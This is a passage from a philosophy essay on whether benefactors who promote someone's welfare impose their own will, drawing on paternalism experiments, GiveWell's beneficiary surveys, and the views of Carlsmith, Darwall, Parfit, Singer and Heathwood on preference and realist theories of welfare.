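Patient helpers set stricter limits than impatient helpers and constrained more people than they meant to. Both groups expected their limits to affect a little under 10% of choosers, but the patient helpers' limits affected more people. In the most patient quarter of restricting helpers, 29.5% underestimated how many choosers they would constrain, compared with 9.0% in the least patient quarter.

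Most helpers made the opposite error and overestimated how many people their limits would affect. On average, helpers expected 56% of people to take the most patient option if free to choose, but 78% did. Ambuehl and colleagues treat this result cautiously because people tend to estimate such shares as more even than they are. If the result is right, many restrictions blocked choices that few people wanted to make.

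These errors should worry a helper whatever her view of welfare. Someone who means to stop one chooser in ten but stops one in five has failed by her own standard. The errors are also hard to correct, since telling helpers how people choose when no one restricts them reduced neither the false consensus effect nor the projection of ideals.

### Overruling an informed wish

One part of the Cologne experiment comes close to testing whether helpers would overrule someone they knew to be well informed. Choosers described themselves as patient or impatient, and as happy with this or often regretful. Helpers saw these descriptions before they decided. The averages that Ambuehl and colleagues report imply that helpers let a regretful impatient chooser take up to about €3.14 on the day, and a happy one up to about €3.45, out of a possible €5. Helpers took some account of the chooser's own view, but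 most of the restriction remained even when the chooser was happy being impatient.

Helpers were no less strict when the experimenters delayed every payment by a week, which removes the lure of immediate cash, so they weren't just trying to protect choosers from that lure either. Still, a chooser can be happy with his impatience in general without having thought about an option that costs him €9, and a helper might doubt that anyone who had thought about it would take it.

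In *Free to Fail?*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) removed this doubt by telling helpers what the recipient would want if he were informed. They recruited 8,004 Americans for one study and 6,033 for another, using quotas to match the general population. The recipient could get either $4 for certain or an even chance of $10 or nothing. He preferred the gamble because he was wrong about the odds, but would have preferred the $4 if he had known the true odds. In the second study, separate groups of helpers faced three different decisions.

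| The helper's decision | Result |
|---|---|
| Impose the $4, or let him choose while mistaken | 35.4% imposed it |
| Tell him the true odds, or let him choose while mistaken | 82.5% told him |
| Give him the $4 or the gamble, with no choice on his part | 69.8% gave the $4 |

The first study, which covered only the first two decisions, had similar results. It made little difference whether the recipient had miscalculated the odds or received wrong information about them.

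So most helpers will correct a mistake, but only about a third will take the decision away from the person who made it. The last row is most relevant to the dilemma. These helpers had to choose for the recipient and knew what he would want if informed, yet 30.2% gave him the gamble. Bartling and colleagues interpret this as a judgment about his welfare that differs from his own preferences. The gamble was worth $5 on average, so some helpers may have thought it was the better deal. Helpers who were more willing to take risks themselves were also less likely to give the safe payment, which suggests that some projected their own preferences onto the recipient.

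The 30.2% figure probably overstates how many people would overrule an informed wish. Helpers who gave the recipient the gamble may have been deferring to the choice he was about to make, and other helpers may have misunderstood the complicated set-up. Only 17.5% declined to tell him the true odds. Bartling and colleagues use this to estimate the share of people who care only about his welfare and judge it differently from him, though some of them may not have cared about him at all. On either figure, most people respect the recipient's informed preference when told plainly what it is.

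The fact that most people do this doesn't make it right, and the Cologne results don't make it wrong to follow one's own ideals. Ambuehl and colleagues take no position on whether the restrictions left choosers better off. A realist might say that if patience really is good for people, those who recognise this will be patient themselves and want others to be patient too, which is the pattern the experiment found. The results do lend some support to Carlsmith's suspicion as a claim about psychology. A benefactor who sincerely believes she is thinking about a stranger's good may largely be going by her own aspirations.

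### Asking the recipients

GiveWell recommends charities to donors, and has to decide how much saving a life counts compared with raising incomes. It first relied heavily on its staff's judgments. Very few researchers had asked people in low-income countries how they would make these trade-offs, according to GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019), so GiveWell then paid IDinsight, a research and advisory organisation, to survey people like those its grants serve.

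IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power* describes a 2018–19 survey of 1,820 low-income people in Ghana and Kenya. Some questions aimed to find the monetary value respondents put on reducing the risk of death. Others asked them to choose, from their community's perspective, between saving lives and giving out cash. Respondents valued averting a death more highly than most extrapolations from richer countries had predicted. They also valued the lives of children under five above those of older people. IDinsight's *Beneficiary Profiles* (2019) notes that this was contrary to the median view at GiveWell.

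Accounts of what GiveWell did with the answers differ. IDinsight, describing its own influence, writes that the answers led GiveWell to give more to health charities, especially those that save young children. GiveWell wrote in 2020 that it did not believe the results were "a true, credible set" of preferences, and it left its trade-off between deaths and income essentially unchanged. Donors' answers made up 60% of the new weights. The survey affected the weights only indirectly, through a standard measure of years of life lost that served partly as a proxy for it. More recently, GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* described the current weights as "partially based" on the survey.

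One reason for doubt was that many respondents chose to save lives no matter how many people would otherwise receive cash. In 2025, IDinsight ran pilots in Kenya and India to see whether better methods would change this. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that responses were no more consistent than in 2019, despite extra checks of understanding, time to think and incentives for honest answers. About a quarter of respondents still said they would choose saving one more child over giving cash to any number of people. Many of those who explained their answers appealed to moral principle, but IDinsight can't rule out that some were refusing to engage with the question.

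A funder therefore has to decide whether these refusals are confusion that she may discount or considered wishes that she should follow. If they are considered wishes, they are largely about other people's children, so they belong in the preference table rather than the welfare table. If a respondent would give up any amount of cash for her community so that one more child could live, a funder who sent the cash anyway because it would do the respondent more good would be doing much the same thing as sending Joe on his cruise.

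## Does it matter whether welfare is an objective fact?

Suppose Joe comes back from his cruise and asks his benefactor why she ignored his request. If she is a realist, she can answer that the cruise was better for him, and that this is true whatever either of them wanted. A subjectivist can give the same answer, but if Joe asks what makes it true, she can point only to her own considered view of what a good life contains. Carlsmith thinks the charge of imposing one's will applies to both benefactors to some extent, but is more serious for the subjectivist.

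### Johnny Appleseed

Carlsmith compares a subjectivist altruist to Johnny Appleseed, who is famous in America for planting apple trees. In the comparison, Appleseed gives apple trees even to farmers who would rather have cherry trees. He does this because he likes giving people apple trees, and he doesn't claim that they make farms objectively better. Similarly, if a subjectivist altruist has decided to treat pleasure as what is good for people, she gives them pleasure even when they want something else more.

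A realist altruist is more like an agronomist who brings apple trees because they suit the soil. Carlsmith compares realism to monotheism and says that a realist who overrules Sally and Bob imposes God's will on them as well as her own.

But the agronomist can point to facts about the soil that may change a farmer's mind, because the farmer usually wants a good harvest. The realist can't change Joe's and Bob's minds this way, because their idealized preferences already take all such facts into account. The realist needs a further fact about what is good for them, one that counts against their choice even though they know everything about their pleasures and prospects.

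The comparison is also a little unfair to the subjectivist, who needn't think of welfare as whatever she wants other people to have. When she relieves a stranger's pain, she is thinking about the pain, and it seems to her really bad for him. Her own attitudes come up only when someone asks what makes it bad. Carlsmith accepts this, but still feels that her preferences, in the background, limit how far she can be guided by other people's wishes, even harmless ones.

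### Being right is not enough

Suppose realism about welfare is true, and walking contributes more to a good life than playing the piano. Then the surgeon who saved the pianist's foot was right about her welfare, but she still has a complaint against him because she begged him to save her hand.

Stephen Darwall's distinction between care and respect, in *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), can explain such complaints. Caring for someone means being guided by what is good for her, while respecting her means giving weight to what she herself holds good, because she is a free agent. If a toddler doesn't want his broccoli, his refusal matters to a caring parent only as a sign that eating it would be unpleasant or frustrating. Once he is a competent adult, his wishes carry weight of their own, and a parent who still considers only his good is being paternalistic, even if the parent is right that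 broccoli is good for him.

So a realist who wants to overrule people must show both that she knows what is good for them and that this knowledge gives her authority over them. Few people would accept the second claim about competent adults. Her beliefs about welfare may also be false. If she acts on the belief that pleasure is the only good and she is wrong, she imposes her own mistake on Sally and Bob. Carlsmith warns against excusing people because they sincerely aim at the good, and mentions Robespierre, who talked constantly of virtue while people were being guillotined.

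Darwall thinks that giving equal weight to everyone's preferences makes more sense as a form of equal respect than as a form of equal care. This suggests how Joe's benefactor can reply to his complaint that she wanted to promote his welfare rather than to respect him or further his projects. She can say that he is asking for something other than benevolence.

Joe's benefactor probably doesn't owe it to him. On Darwall's account, a person's values give other people reasons to let that person pursue them. The benefactor doesn't stop Joe from working for a utopia by declining to pay for it, so she may respect him in this sense and still send him the ticket.

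Realism about welfare helps the benefactor answer the charge that her choice was arbitrary. If the wildflower guide really is better for Billy, Granny has done more than favor her own taste over his, though she may still have given his wishes too little weight.

### Who says that imposing is wrong?

A subjectivist can also turn Carlsmith's argument against him. According to subjectivism, no objective fact settles whether Granny or Billy is right about his present, or whether she should defer to him. She has a reason not to impose her will only if her own idealized attitudes support one. If she has thought it over and is happy to impose wildflowers on her grandson, her critics can dislike what she does but can't show that she has made a mistake.

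Deferring to someone's wishes differs from imposing your own, even though every deliberate act expresses the will of the person doing it. Granny would also be acting on her own will if she bought the Xbox, and Johnny Appleseed would still be doing what he liked if he started asking farmers which trees they wanted. But if Billy had wanted a drum kit, a deferential Granny would have bought him one, while the actual Granny would still have bought the guide. Realists and subjectivists can agree on this difference, though subjectivism leaves open how much anyone should care about it.

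Carlsmith's claim depends on people minding the imposition of tastes, and most do. Many would let a doctor overrule them on a matter of fact but would resent being overruled on a matter of taste. If a subjectivist feels this way and thinks welfare is at bottom a matter of attitudes, she can't excuse overruling someone by saying she is correcting a factual mistake, though she would have accepted that excuse if it were available. Imposing her will is then worse for her than for a realist. A subjectivist who has never minded imposing her tastes doesn't need the excuse.

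### If everyone would agree in the end

Some realists expect that everyone would agree about value after enough reflection. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer prefers the word "objectivism" to "realism". In the Institute of Art and Ideas interview *Mapping morality* (2022), he says that on this view moral judgments can be true or false, and all rational beings would in principle agree about them.

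Sally and Bob's case shows how much difference such agreement could make. Suppose that reflection would lead them both to give each person's pleasure equal weight. Each would then score the options like this:

- (a) 5 units each: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 5
- (b) 9 units for Sally: 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.5

Both would prefer (a) on reflection, so the hedonist who chose it would be satisfying their idealized preferences. They might still be angry with her today, and Carlsmith says only that convergence would somewhat weaken the charge of paternalism. Convergence would also make the second horn less of a problem, because if enough reflection would end Clippy's interest in paperclips, satisfying her idealized preferences wouldn't require making any.

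But this works only if people agree about a great deal. Sally must accept that pleasure is good and that her own pleasure matters no more than Bob's. Parfit was a realist, but he did not think reason always requires such impartiality. He imagined a shipwreck after which you can save either your own life or that of a stranger who would live longer. Saving yourself would make the outcome only slightly worse, and Parfit thought you would have sufficient reason to do it. If he is right, Sally can know every truth about value and still reasonably prefer 9 units for herself to 5 units each.

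Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek disagree with Parfit. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016), they argue that all reasons for action are impartial, so the stranger's longer future gives you more reason to save her. They point out that evolution would favour looking after oneself, but seldom making sacrifices for strangers. Our belief that we have special reasons to favour ourselves may therefore be a product of evolution, while the belief in universal benevolence is more likely to come from reason. They call this argument persuasive but not decisive.

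If a benefactor is acting for one person's sake, even complete agreement about value wouldn't settle what she should do. Joe could agree that the cruise is better for him and still ask for the utopia.

Carlsmith assumes that Clippy and Joe would never come to value the same things. He doesn't argue for this in the essay, but it is a natural assumption for a subjectivist, because reflection starts from the attitudes someone already has. Learning more about metallurgy would make Clippy better at producing paperclips, but it is hard to see which fact would make her stop wanting them. A realist may say she is missing a fact about value, but a subjectivist doesn't think there are any such facts. Humans start from more similar attitudes. Carlsmith thinks most of them share much the same picture of a flourishing life, at least for present-day practical purposes, so most of the people Johnny Appleseed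 meets are happy to grow apples.

Persistent disagreement would be awkward for realists too. Singer told Walker, in *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, that Parfit worried about fundamental disagreement among thoughtful and informed people because it casts doubt on whether basic ethical questions have true answers. Parfit was particularly troubled that Bernard Williams, a philosopher he admired, thought all reasons depend on a person's own projects, and according to Walker, Parfit would cry about it.

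The same worry applies to the realist benefactor. Sally and Bob are fully informed and have reflected carefully, yet they reject the benefactor's choice. Either they are missing something she sees, or she should be less confident that she is right.

### Singer's change of mind

Singer was a preference utilitarian for most of his career, but he later became a hedonist. He also changed his metaethics, and the two changes are easy to confuse.

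At Oxford, Singer studied under R. M. Hare, who held that moral judgments are prescriptions that a speaker must be willing to apply to everyone in relevantly similar circumstances. Hare thought this requires the speaker to imagine being in each person's position and weigh all their preferences as if they were her own, which leads to preference utilitarianism. Singer also accepted David Hume's view that reasons for action must start from a desire.

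Singer came to think that Hare's argument rested too heavily on the meanings of moral words. It doesn't apply to someone who refuses to use moral language. As Singer told the Institute of Art and Ideas, such a person would seem to have no reason, apart from self-interest, not to punch somebody in the face. He tried for years, without success, to avoid this conclusion while keeping Hare's framework. Around the same time, he read a draft of Parfit's *On What Matters*, which convinced him that objectivism was a viable alternative.

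Parfit argued that reasons do not come from desires, and one of his main examples is agony. Everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony, but if reasons depended on present desires, a man who didn't care about next year's agony would have no reason to avoid it. A subjectivist can reply that the man will certainly care once the agony begins, and that this future desire gives him a reason now.

Singer gave Walker a more ordinary example. On Hume's view, if you want oranges, you have a reason to go to the supermarket. Parfit would ask whether the oranges would be good for you, perhaps because you would enjoy them. On his view, merely wanting them would give you no reason to get them.

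Singer changed his metaethics gradually. *Singer's shift?* (Camosy 2012) quotes him as saying in May 2011 that he no longer held Hume's view of practical reason. In a book published that year, Singer wrote that he was more willing to consider the idea of objective ethical truths, but did not yet accept it. In *Twenty Questions*, he credits Parfit's arguments with helping to persuade him that objective reasons exist.

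Singer explains his move to hedonism separately. When he and de Lazari-Radek began writing *The Point of View of the Universe*, he still considered himself a preference utilitarian, though he already had doubts. De Lazari-Radek drew on Sidgwick to criticise the preference view, and had a reply to the experience machine, which many philosophers regard as a serious objection to hedonism. Singer calls this the "final push".

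Others have linked the two changes more closely. Perry writes in *God, the Good, and Utilitarianism* that Parfit and Sidgwick prompted Singer to rethink the concept of the good. A review of *The Point of View of the Universe* notes that Singer gave up both Hare's metaethics and the preference theory. But in neither account does Singer say that one change caused the other, and neither change requires the other. A realist can hold that people are objectively better off when they get what they want, and a subjectivist can care only about other people's pleasure. Singer also accepts Sidgwick's axiom that one individual's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe, but this leaves open what anyone's good consists of.

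Someone who thinks that merely wanting an orange gives you no reason to get it may find it odd that getting it would improve your life merely because you wanted it. So Singer's new metaethics probably made the preference theory less attractive to him, even if it took de Lazari-Radek's arguments to make him abandon it.

### What one should want for someone's sake

Darwall also traces the appeal of preference theories to a mistake about reasons. Philosophers often assume that if something is good for a person, he must himself have a reason to want it. This makes it natural to look for his good among the things he values.

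Darwall replies with the case of a depressed man who would rather stay at home and sleep than go out with friends. The man agrees that going out would be better for him, but asks why that matters, since he doesn't think he is worth caring for. He is wrong, but he isn't contradicting himself, so it can't be part of the meaning of "good for him" that he has a reason to want it. But somebody who cared about him would see a reason to want it for him.

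Darwall therefore defines what is good for a person as what one should want for him, for his sake, insofar as one cares about him. The phrase "for his sake" is important because one could want someone's welfare to increase as an end in itself, the way a miser wants money, without caring about the person. Someone who does care will be sad for him when he suffers, not just disappointed that his welfare is low.

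This definition looks promising for a subjectivist because it ties welfare to an attitude. Defining care as wanting what is good for someone would be circular, so Darwall leaves care undefined and treats it as sympathetic concern, a state that psychologists can identify. The definition also rules out some of the helper's motives. If Granny buys the guide because she wants company on her walks, she isn't choosing it for Billy's sake. A hedonist who only wants more pleasure in the world, and regards people as places where it can occur, isn't acting for anyone's sake either.

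The difficulty is the word "should" in "what one should want for someone's sake". Darwall imagines a novelist who is happy because he believes his book has sold 10,000 copies, when it has sold 12. Two people who care about him can agree on all the other facts and still disagree about whether this illusion is good for him. Darwall concludes that they disagree about what one should want for the novelist's sake. A realist can say that one of them is right. For a subjectivist, the answer depends on idealized attitudes, and if the two friends' idealized attitudes differ, the illusion may be good for him by one friend's standard and not by the other's. Similarly, Granny and an indulgent uncle may both love Billy, know him well and want different things for him.

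A subjectivist could try to avoid this by saying that what is good for Billy is what he would want for himself, on reflection, insofar as he cared about himself. The standard would then be Billy's rather than Granny's. But this is a restricted preference theory, and it still implies that Joe should go on the cruise. It also has to explain what the depressed man would want if he cared about himself more than he does.

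If the standard is the helper's, Darwall's account limits her judgment but still relies on it. She has to ask what she would want for this particular person out of concern for him, which is a better question than what she would like the world to contain. The answer would be the same whoever was helping if everyone who cared about the person would, on reflection, want the same things for him. This requires less agreement than a convergence of all values, because Clippy cares about nobody and so would not have to agree, but Granny and the uncle would still have to agree about the Xbox.

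## Are wishes about other people and distant things part of a person's welfare?

A benefactor who distrusts her own taste could go by what people want, but leave out wishes that have nothing to do with their own lives. She would buy Billy the Xbox he wants without having to claim that a utopia Joe never sees benefits him.

The best-known argument for such a restriction is Parfit's case of the stranger. You sympathize with a sick stranger and strongly want him to recover. He does, but you never hear of it. Parfit finds it implausible that his recovery makes your own life go better, and thinks the Success Theory, which counts only preferences about one's own life, is an improvement.

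### Which wishes are about one's own life?

The Success Theory still counts some things that happen far away and without a person's knowledge. Parfit imagines an exile who can never again have news of his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, a Success Theorist holds that this isn't bad for the exile, however much he wanted the child to live. But suppose the children fail in life partly because of how he raised them. The education he chose makes one of them unemployable, and another becomes a petty thief. He strongly wanted to be a successful parent and was not, so on this theory his own life has gone worse even though he never finds out. Parfit adds that it would make no difference if the children failed only after his death, because his death just guarantees that he will never know.

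Parfit argues that a person can't make all his wishes count toward his welfare by wanting to live a life in which they all come true, because this isn't really a desire about his own life. Similarly, when a man cuts his cheek while shaving, it becomes true that Confucius lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but nothing has happened to Confucius.

It is still hard to say which wishes count toward a person's welfare. A Success Theorist could count Joe's wish for the utopia if he has spent twenty years working for it, since its arrival would make his life's work a success, but not if he has only hoped for it. That may be right about whose life would go better, but it would be hard to explain to a bystander who wanted the utopia just as much.

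Heathwood (2020) writes in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* that the problem of remote wishes has "no received solution", and he offers a counterexample to Parfit's solution. Many sports fans want their team to win as strongly as they want things for themselves, and a victory seems to be good for them. A hedonist would count the fans' pleasure in the victory, so it would be strange for a preference theorist to exclude their wish for it.

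Perhaps the fan benefits only because she learns the result. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, considers a theory on which a wish matters only if its fulfilment enters the person's awareness. You would then benefit from the stranger's recovery if someone told you about it, but not otherwise. The drawback is that a man whose wife has an affair he never discovers is no worse off for it, even if he cared very much that she be faithful. Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, adds the case of two businessmen who want love and respect but have no opinion about whether they get any, when in fact only one of them does. His life seems better than the other's, but on a theory that requires awareness they are equally well off.

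### Can anyone sacrifice his own good?

Mark Overvold had a different reason for restricting the theory. He argued in 1980 that without a restriction, self-sacrifice becomes impossible. *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* quotes his example of a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. He isn't rich, but he has a large life insurance policy, so he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. The sons graduate and lead happy lives. The father seems plainly to have given up his own good for theirs. Overvold's argument that a preference theorist can't agree runs roughly like this:

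1. An act is a self-sacrifice only if the agent does it voluntarily, knows what will follow, and would have been better off doing something else.
2. If he does it voluntarily, it is what he most wants to do.
3. If he also knows and vividly appreciates what will follow, it is what he would most want on reflection.
4. If welfare is getting what one most wants on reflection, the act is therefore the best one for him.
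5. So it isn't a self-sacrifice.

Overvold's remedy was to count only wishes for things that cannot happen unless the person exists at the time. The sons can graduate without their father, so his wish for them to graduate no longer counts towards his welfare. Carlsmith, by contrast, can accept the unrestricted theory. He agrees that it erases the line between a person's selfish and generous wishes, but he thinks benefactors come into conflict with generous people like Bob when they insist on that line.

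Heathwood thinks that preference theorists can allow for self-sacrifice without excluding any wishes. Instead of asking people to rank whole lives, they should take each possible life, add up the wishes that come true in it, weighted by strength, and subtract those that don't. The father preferred the short life, but the long one could have contained decades of satisfied wishes, enough to outweigh his recurring regret about the college, in which case he gave up the life that was better for him.

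To show that someone could knowingly choose a life with less satisfaction in it, Heathwood imagines a good Samaritan to whom an evil genius offers two lives. In the first, she lives in decadence and wants to, while everyone else is miserable and she doesn't mind. In the second, she toils and hates it, while everyone else flourishes and she doesn't care. She chooses the second, even though she knows that the first would satisfy far more of the desires she would have.

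Her choice is a good answer to Overvold, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to help her. A benefactor who followed this theory and acted for the Samaritan's sake alone would give her the decadence she had refused. Although the theory counts every wish, the benefactor would still be imposing their will on her, because the life that satisfies the most wishes may not be the life the person wants.

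Adding up wishes has another odd result. Parfit imagines telling you that he will improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. Every morning you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and you will always have one available. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful. If welfare is the sum of satisfied desires, the drug should make you better off, but hardly anyone would want this. Parfit concludes that only global preferences should count, meaning preferences about all or part of one's life, considered as a whole. This handles the drug case, because hardly anyone would prefer a life of addiction. But the father's preference to die was also global, so this restriction doesn't exclude it.

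### Doing what one has no wish to do

In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) tries to deal with the father and the addict together by separating two senses of "want". In the behavioural sense, you want whatever you are disposed to try to get, so you always want what you voluntarily choose. In the other sense, you want only what appeals to you, and you can choose something that doesn't. Heathwood borrows an example from Justin Gosling. A man longs to go for a walk in the country, but a note arrives from a depressed acquaintance who relies on his company. The man visits him with a sinking heart. He wanted to visit in the behavioural sense, but if you asked him, he would say he wanted the walk.

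Heathwood proposes that a want bears on a person's welfare only if its object genuinely attracts them. On his view, the addict's injections do him no good, because he is driven to take them but doesn't find them appealing. The proposal also accounts for small sacrifices. Suppose you and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza, and you let her have it by pretending to be full. You crave it all evening but never regret your choice. Adding up your future wishes doesn't show that you lost anything, because going without the slice doesn't deprive you of any later satisfactions. On Heathwood's view you did lose something, because the slice appealed to you and your friend's having it didn't.

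If you had been delighted to see her eat it, and would have felt guilty eating it yourself, then giving it away might have been best for you. Heathwood accepts this, which gives his proposal an advantage over theories that exclude all altruistic wishes, since devoted parents do seem to benefit when their children thrive. On the same grounds, Joe's enthusiasm for the utopia could count towards his welfare, and Bob's enthusiasm for Sally's pleasure could count towards Bob's.

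However, attraction alone can't explain the case of the stranger, because your wish for his recovery was warm and sincere. The proposal also excludes what people do from conviction alone. Suppose a benefactor has the last slice and you ask her to give it to your friend because, on reflection, you believe that is the decent thing to do. If she acts for your sake and goes by what appeals to you, she will give it to you instead.

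### Tennis balls and blades of grass

Some wishes seem too pointless to matter to anyone's welfare. A man might want there to be an even number of tennis balls in a far-away box that he will never see. John Rawls imagined another man, who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. In Parfit's version, this man knows he could make great and useful progress in applied mathematics but would still rather count grass.

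The Success Theory excludes the first wish but counts the second, because counting grass is something the man does with his own life. So a restriction to one's own life doesn't reliably exclude pointless wishes. Idealization doesn't either, since Heathwood can't see why full information must end every wish of this kind. If "reflection" includes dropping wishes for things that aren't worth having, then some things are worth having whether or not anyone wants them, and this is no longer a preference theory. Sidgwick did abandon the preference theory, and concluded that a person's good is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason.

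Carlsmith is more sympathetic to these men than he thinks most people are. He imagines the first man hoping, praying and weeping over the tennis balls, and says he would be happy to add one to the box, partly because the favour is easy and partly because he feels a pull to help when he tries to see the world through the man's eyes. He says of the grass-counter that people are into all kinds of things, and that his own interests might look silly to aliens.

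A realist is more likely to say that these men are blind to what is valuable and that indulging them does them no good, which is hard for a subjectivist to say. But someone can be glad to add the ball without thinking that it is good for the man. Suppose he also has a toothache, and would rather have the ball than a cure. Someone who adds the ball may be sorry about the tooth and feel that she has been kind to him without making him better off. Carlsmith leaves open whether he would pay as much for the ball as he would to help someone flourish in a more ordinary way.

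### Accepting the odd results

A theorist could also accept that all such wishes matter. Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, defends the simplest possible theory, on which every satisfied desire benefits the person who has it, in proportion to its strength. He wants people in the 29th century to flourish, the number of atoms in the universe to be prime, and Napoleon's favourite colour to have been blue (examples he borrows from the literature), and he accepts that he is better off if these desires are satisfied. He adds that if you want a stranger to recover, what is good for you is the recovery together with your wanting it, never the recovery by itself.

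Lukas mentions an example from Joel Feinberg in favour of counting so many wishes. Judy spends thirty years building up an institution that collapses in disgrace a month before she dies, and her friends hide the news from her. Her life seems to have gone worse. A Success Theorist can explain why, since Judy's ambitions were about her own life, but a hedonist can't. The example supports counting things people never find out about, but it gives no reason to count a wish about Napoleon's favourite colour.

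Lukas suggests that wishes about other people and distant things seem irrelevant to a person's welfare because they are usually few and weak, so people mistake a tiny benefit for none. In reply, Yu imagines someone who strongly wishes for every sick stranger he meets to recover, and they all do. He still doesn't seem to gain much.

Yu's own defence is that the examples leave out desires that a realistic person would have. Someone who cares about a stranger's recovery would normally also want to know whether it happened, and people in these examples never find out. Not knowing can offset the benefit of the satisfied wish. If your desire for the recovery has a strength of 6 and your desire to know about it has a strength of 5, you gain only 1 when the stranger recovers and you never hear about it.

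This explains why you don't seem to do well out of the recovery, and it requires no restriction. But your curiosity goes unsatisfied whatever happens to the stranger. If he dies, you are at −6 − 5 = −11, so his recovery still makes a difference of 12 to you, just as it would if you had no curiosity. Anyone who thought the recovery made no difference to your welfare will still object. The defence also works less well for people who don't want to know. The man with the tennis balls, for example, might care only about how many are in the box.

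### Ann's friends and Ben

Counting wishes about other people also affects how a benefactor divides things between people. Suppose Ann has 100 friends who each care a tenth as much about her pleasure as about their own, and nobody cares about Ben. The benefactor can give Ann one unit of pleasure or Ben ten, and Ann's friends will never learn which the benefactor chose.

| | One unit for Ann | Ten units for Ben |
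|---|---|---|
| Recipient's preference score | 1 | 10 |
| Ann's friends' preference scores | 100 × 0.1 = 10 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 10 |

A preference utilitarian gives the unit to Ann. With 90 friends the options would tie, and with fewer the benefactor would help Ben.

This looks unfair to Ben. He would get ten times as much pleasure as Ann, and he loses only because he has no friends. Ann's pleasure counts once because she wants it and ten more times because others want it for her. Someone who gives equal weight to equal welfare shouldn't treat a popular person's pleasure as eleven times as important as a lonely person's.

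Ann's friends can reply that nobody has counted anything twice. The table has one score for each person, and theirs depend on Ann. Suppose the benefactor could instead give each friend a biscuit worth a tenth of a unit of pleasure. A hedonist would count those biscuits as 10 units in total. Each friend is indifferent between having the biscuit and Ann's having her unit, so why should his preference for a biscuit count, but not his preference for something for Ann? Helping Ben would also disappoint 101 people and please only one.

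The friends' arithmetic is correct, but 100 people would enjoy something if the friends got the biscuits, and only one will if Ann gets her unit. Whether the friends' wishes should count against Ben's pleasure depends on whether fulfilling them benefits the friends, which is the original question about the stranger. If your life doesn't go better when the stranger recovers, the friends' lives don't go better when Ann has a pleasure they never hear about, and the benefactor should help Ben.

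The benefactor could take this view of Ann's friends and still defer to Bob. Bob wants to give up pleasure he would otherwise have, while Ann's friends give up nothing and Ben would lose out if their wish were granted. A rule that people may redirect their own benefits, but may not add weight to someone else's claim, would let her treat the two cases differently. But this rule is about when to defer to people's wishes, and following it doesn't make those wishes part of their welfare.

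### What a benefactor may ignore

Each restriction permits a benefactor to ignore some wishes. Suppose she is acting only for someone's sake and can either give him a small treat or do what he asks.

| Wishes that count | A request she may turn down in favour of the treat |
|---|---|
| Those about one's own life | Help to bring about a utopia he won't see |
| Those for things that can happen only while one exists | Save the local football club he supports |
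| Those whose fulfilment one learns of | Keep his diaries private after his death |
| Those that don't aim at other people's good | Pay for his daughter's treatment |
| Those for things one finds appealing | Make a donation he thinks is right but has no enthusiasm for |

The person could care about any of these far more than about the treat. If he enjoyed some of their effects, the benefactor would have a reason to agree, but only because of that enjoyment.

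Some restrictions are worse than others. Heathwood's appeal to attraction would support Joe and Bob, and most people's considered wishes are probably for things they find appealing. But a conflict is easy to construct for any restriction that makes a difference. Suppose a theory excludes a wish that someone would keep on reflection, and he wants it fulfilled more than he wants some treat that does count towards his welfare. He would choose the wish, while a benefactor who promotes his welfare would choose the treat. A restriction can avoid such conflicts only by excluding no wish that would survive reflection, and then it makes no difference.

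So no restriction escapes the first horn, though a restricted theory could still be true. The stranger's recovery is more plausibly good for the stranger than for you, and most people would say that the father gave up something of his own. But he could do so only because what was good for him differed from what he most wanted on reflection. When the two differ, someone promoting a person's good may have to refuse him what he most wants.

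## Do idealized preferences still belong to the person?

A benefactor on the second horn of the dilemma serves all of a person's idealized preferences, so she can give Joe his chance of a utopia. But what people would want on reflection may differ from what they ask for. Suppose a thirsty woman reaches for a glass of water, not knowing it is poisoned. A benefactor who takes the glass away goes against what the woman wants at that moment, but few people would say the benefactor is imposing her will, since the woman will be grateful once she learns of the poison.

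Cases like this lead most preference theorists to idealize. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, describes a consensus among them that satisfying a person's actual desires isn't what makes her well off, though he disputes it. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives two further examples in which what a person wants differs from what would benefit her. One woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, but they are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. Someone else has no desire for pineapple but would love it if she tried it.

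The woman with the glass would accept the correction at once. Other corrections take longer and change more about a person, so it is harder to say that the resulting preferences are still that person's own.

### Three ways to idealize

In a passage Sobel quotes, Sidgwick required a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting something would be like. The emotional part matters because a man can know that a night job would make him lonely without appreciating that loneliness the way someone who has worked nights for a year does.

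Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) describes a procedure that resembles therapy. A person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, at moments when they could affect her, while nobody rewards her or tries to persuade her. Any desire that survives this counts as rational. Someone who has avoided dogs since one bit her at age four might lose her aversion after enough exposure to the facts about dogs. If she doesn't, the aversion is rational in Brandt's sense, even if it looks odd.

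Peter Railton's version turns the informed self into an adviser, which might help when the two selves need different things. A tourist lost in Lisbon needs a map, but a fully informed version of her would not want one, since she would already know every street. Railton therefore asks what the informed self would want her uninformed self to seek, given the uninformed self's position. The informed tourist would tell the lost one to buy a map.

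Some philosophers who use idealization to explain reasons or value require less of it. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs, and that David Lewis required only that she imagine her options accurately.

### Why should a subjectivist idealize?

David Enoch's 2005 article *Why Idealize?* asks why anyone who thinks that attitudes make things valuable should look beyond the attitudes people actually have. Enoch compares idealization to checking a watch's batteries before using it to find out the time. Checking makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, whatever it read would be right, and there would be no point in checking. Similarly, it makes sense to inform people before consulting their desires if those desires are evidence of what is good for them independently of the desires. A subjectivist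 can't give this reason, because she thinks the desires make things good for them.

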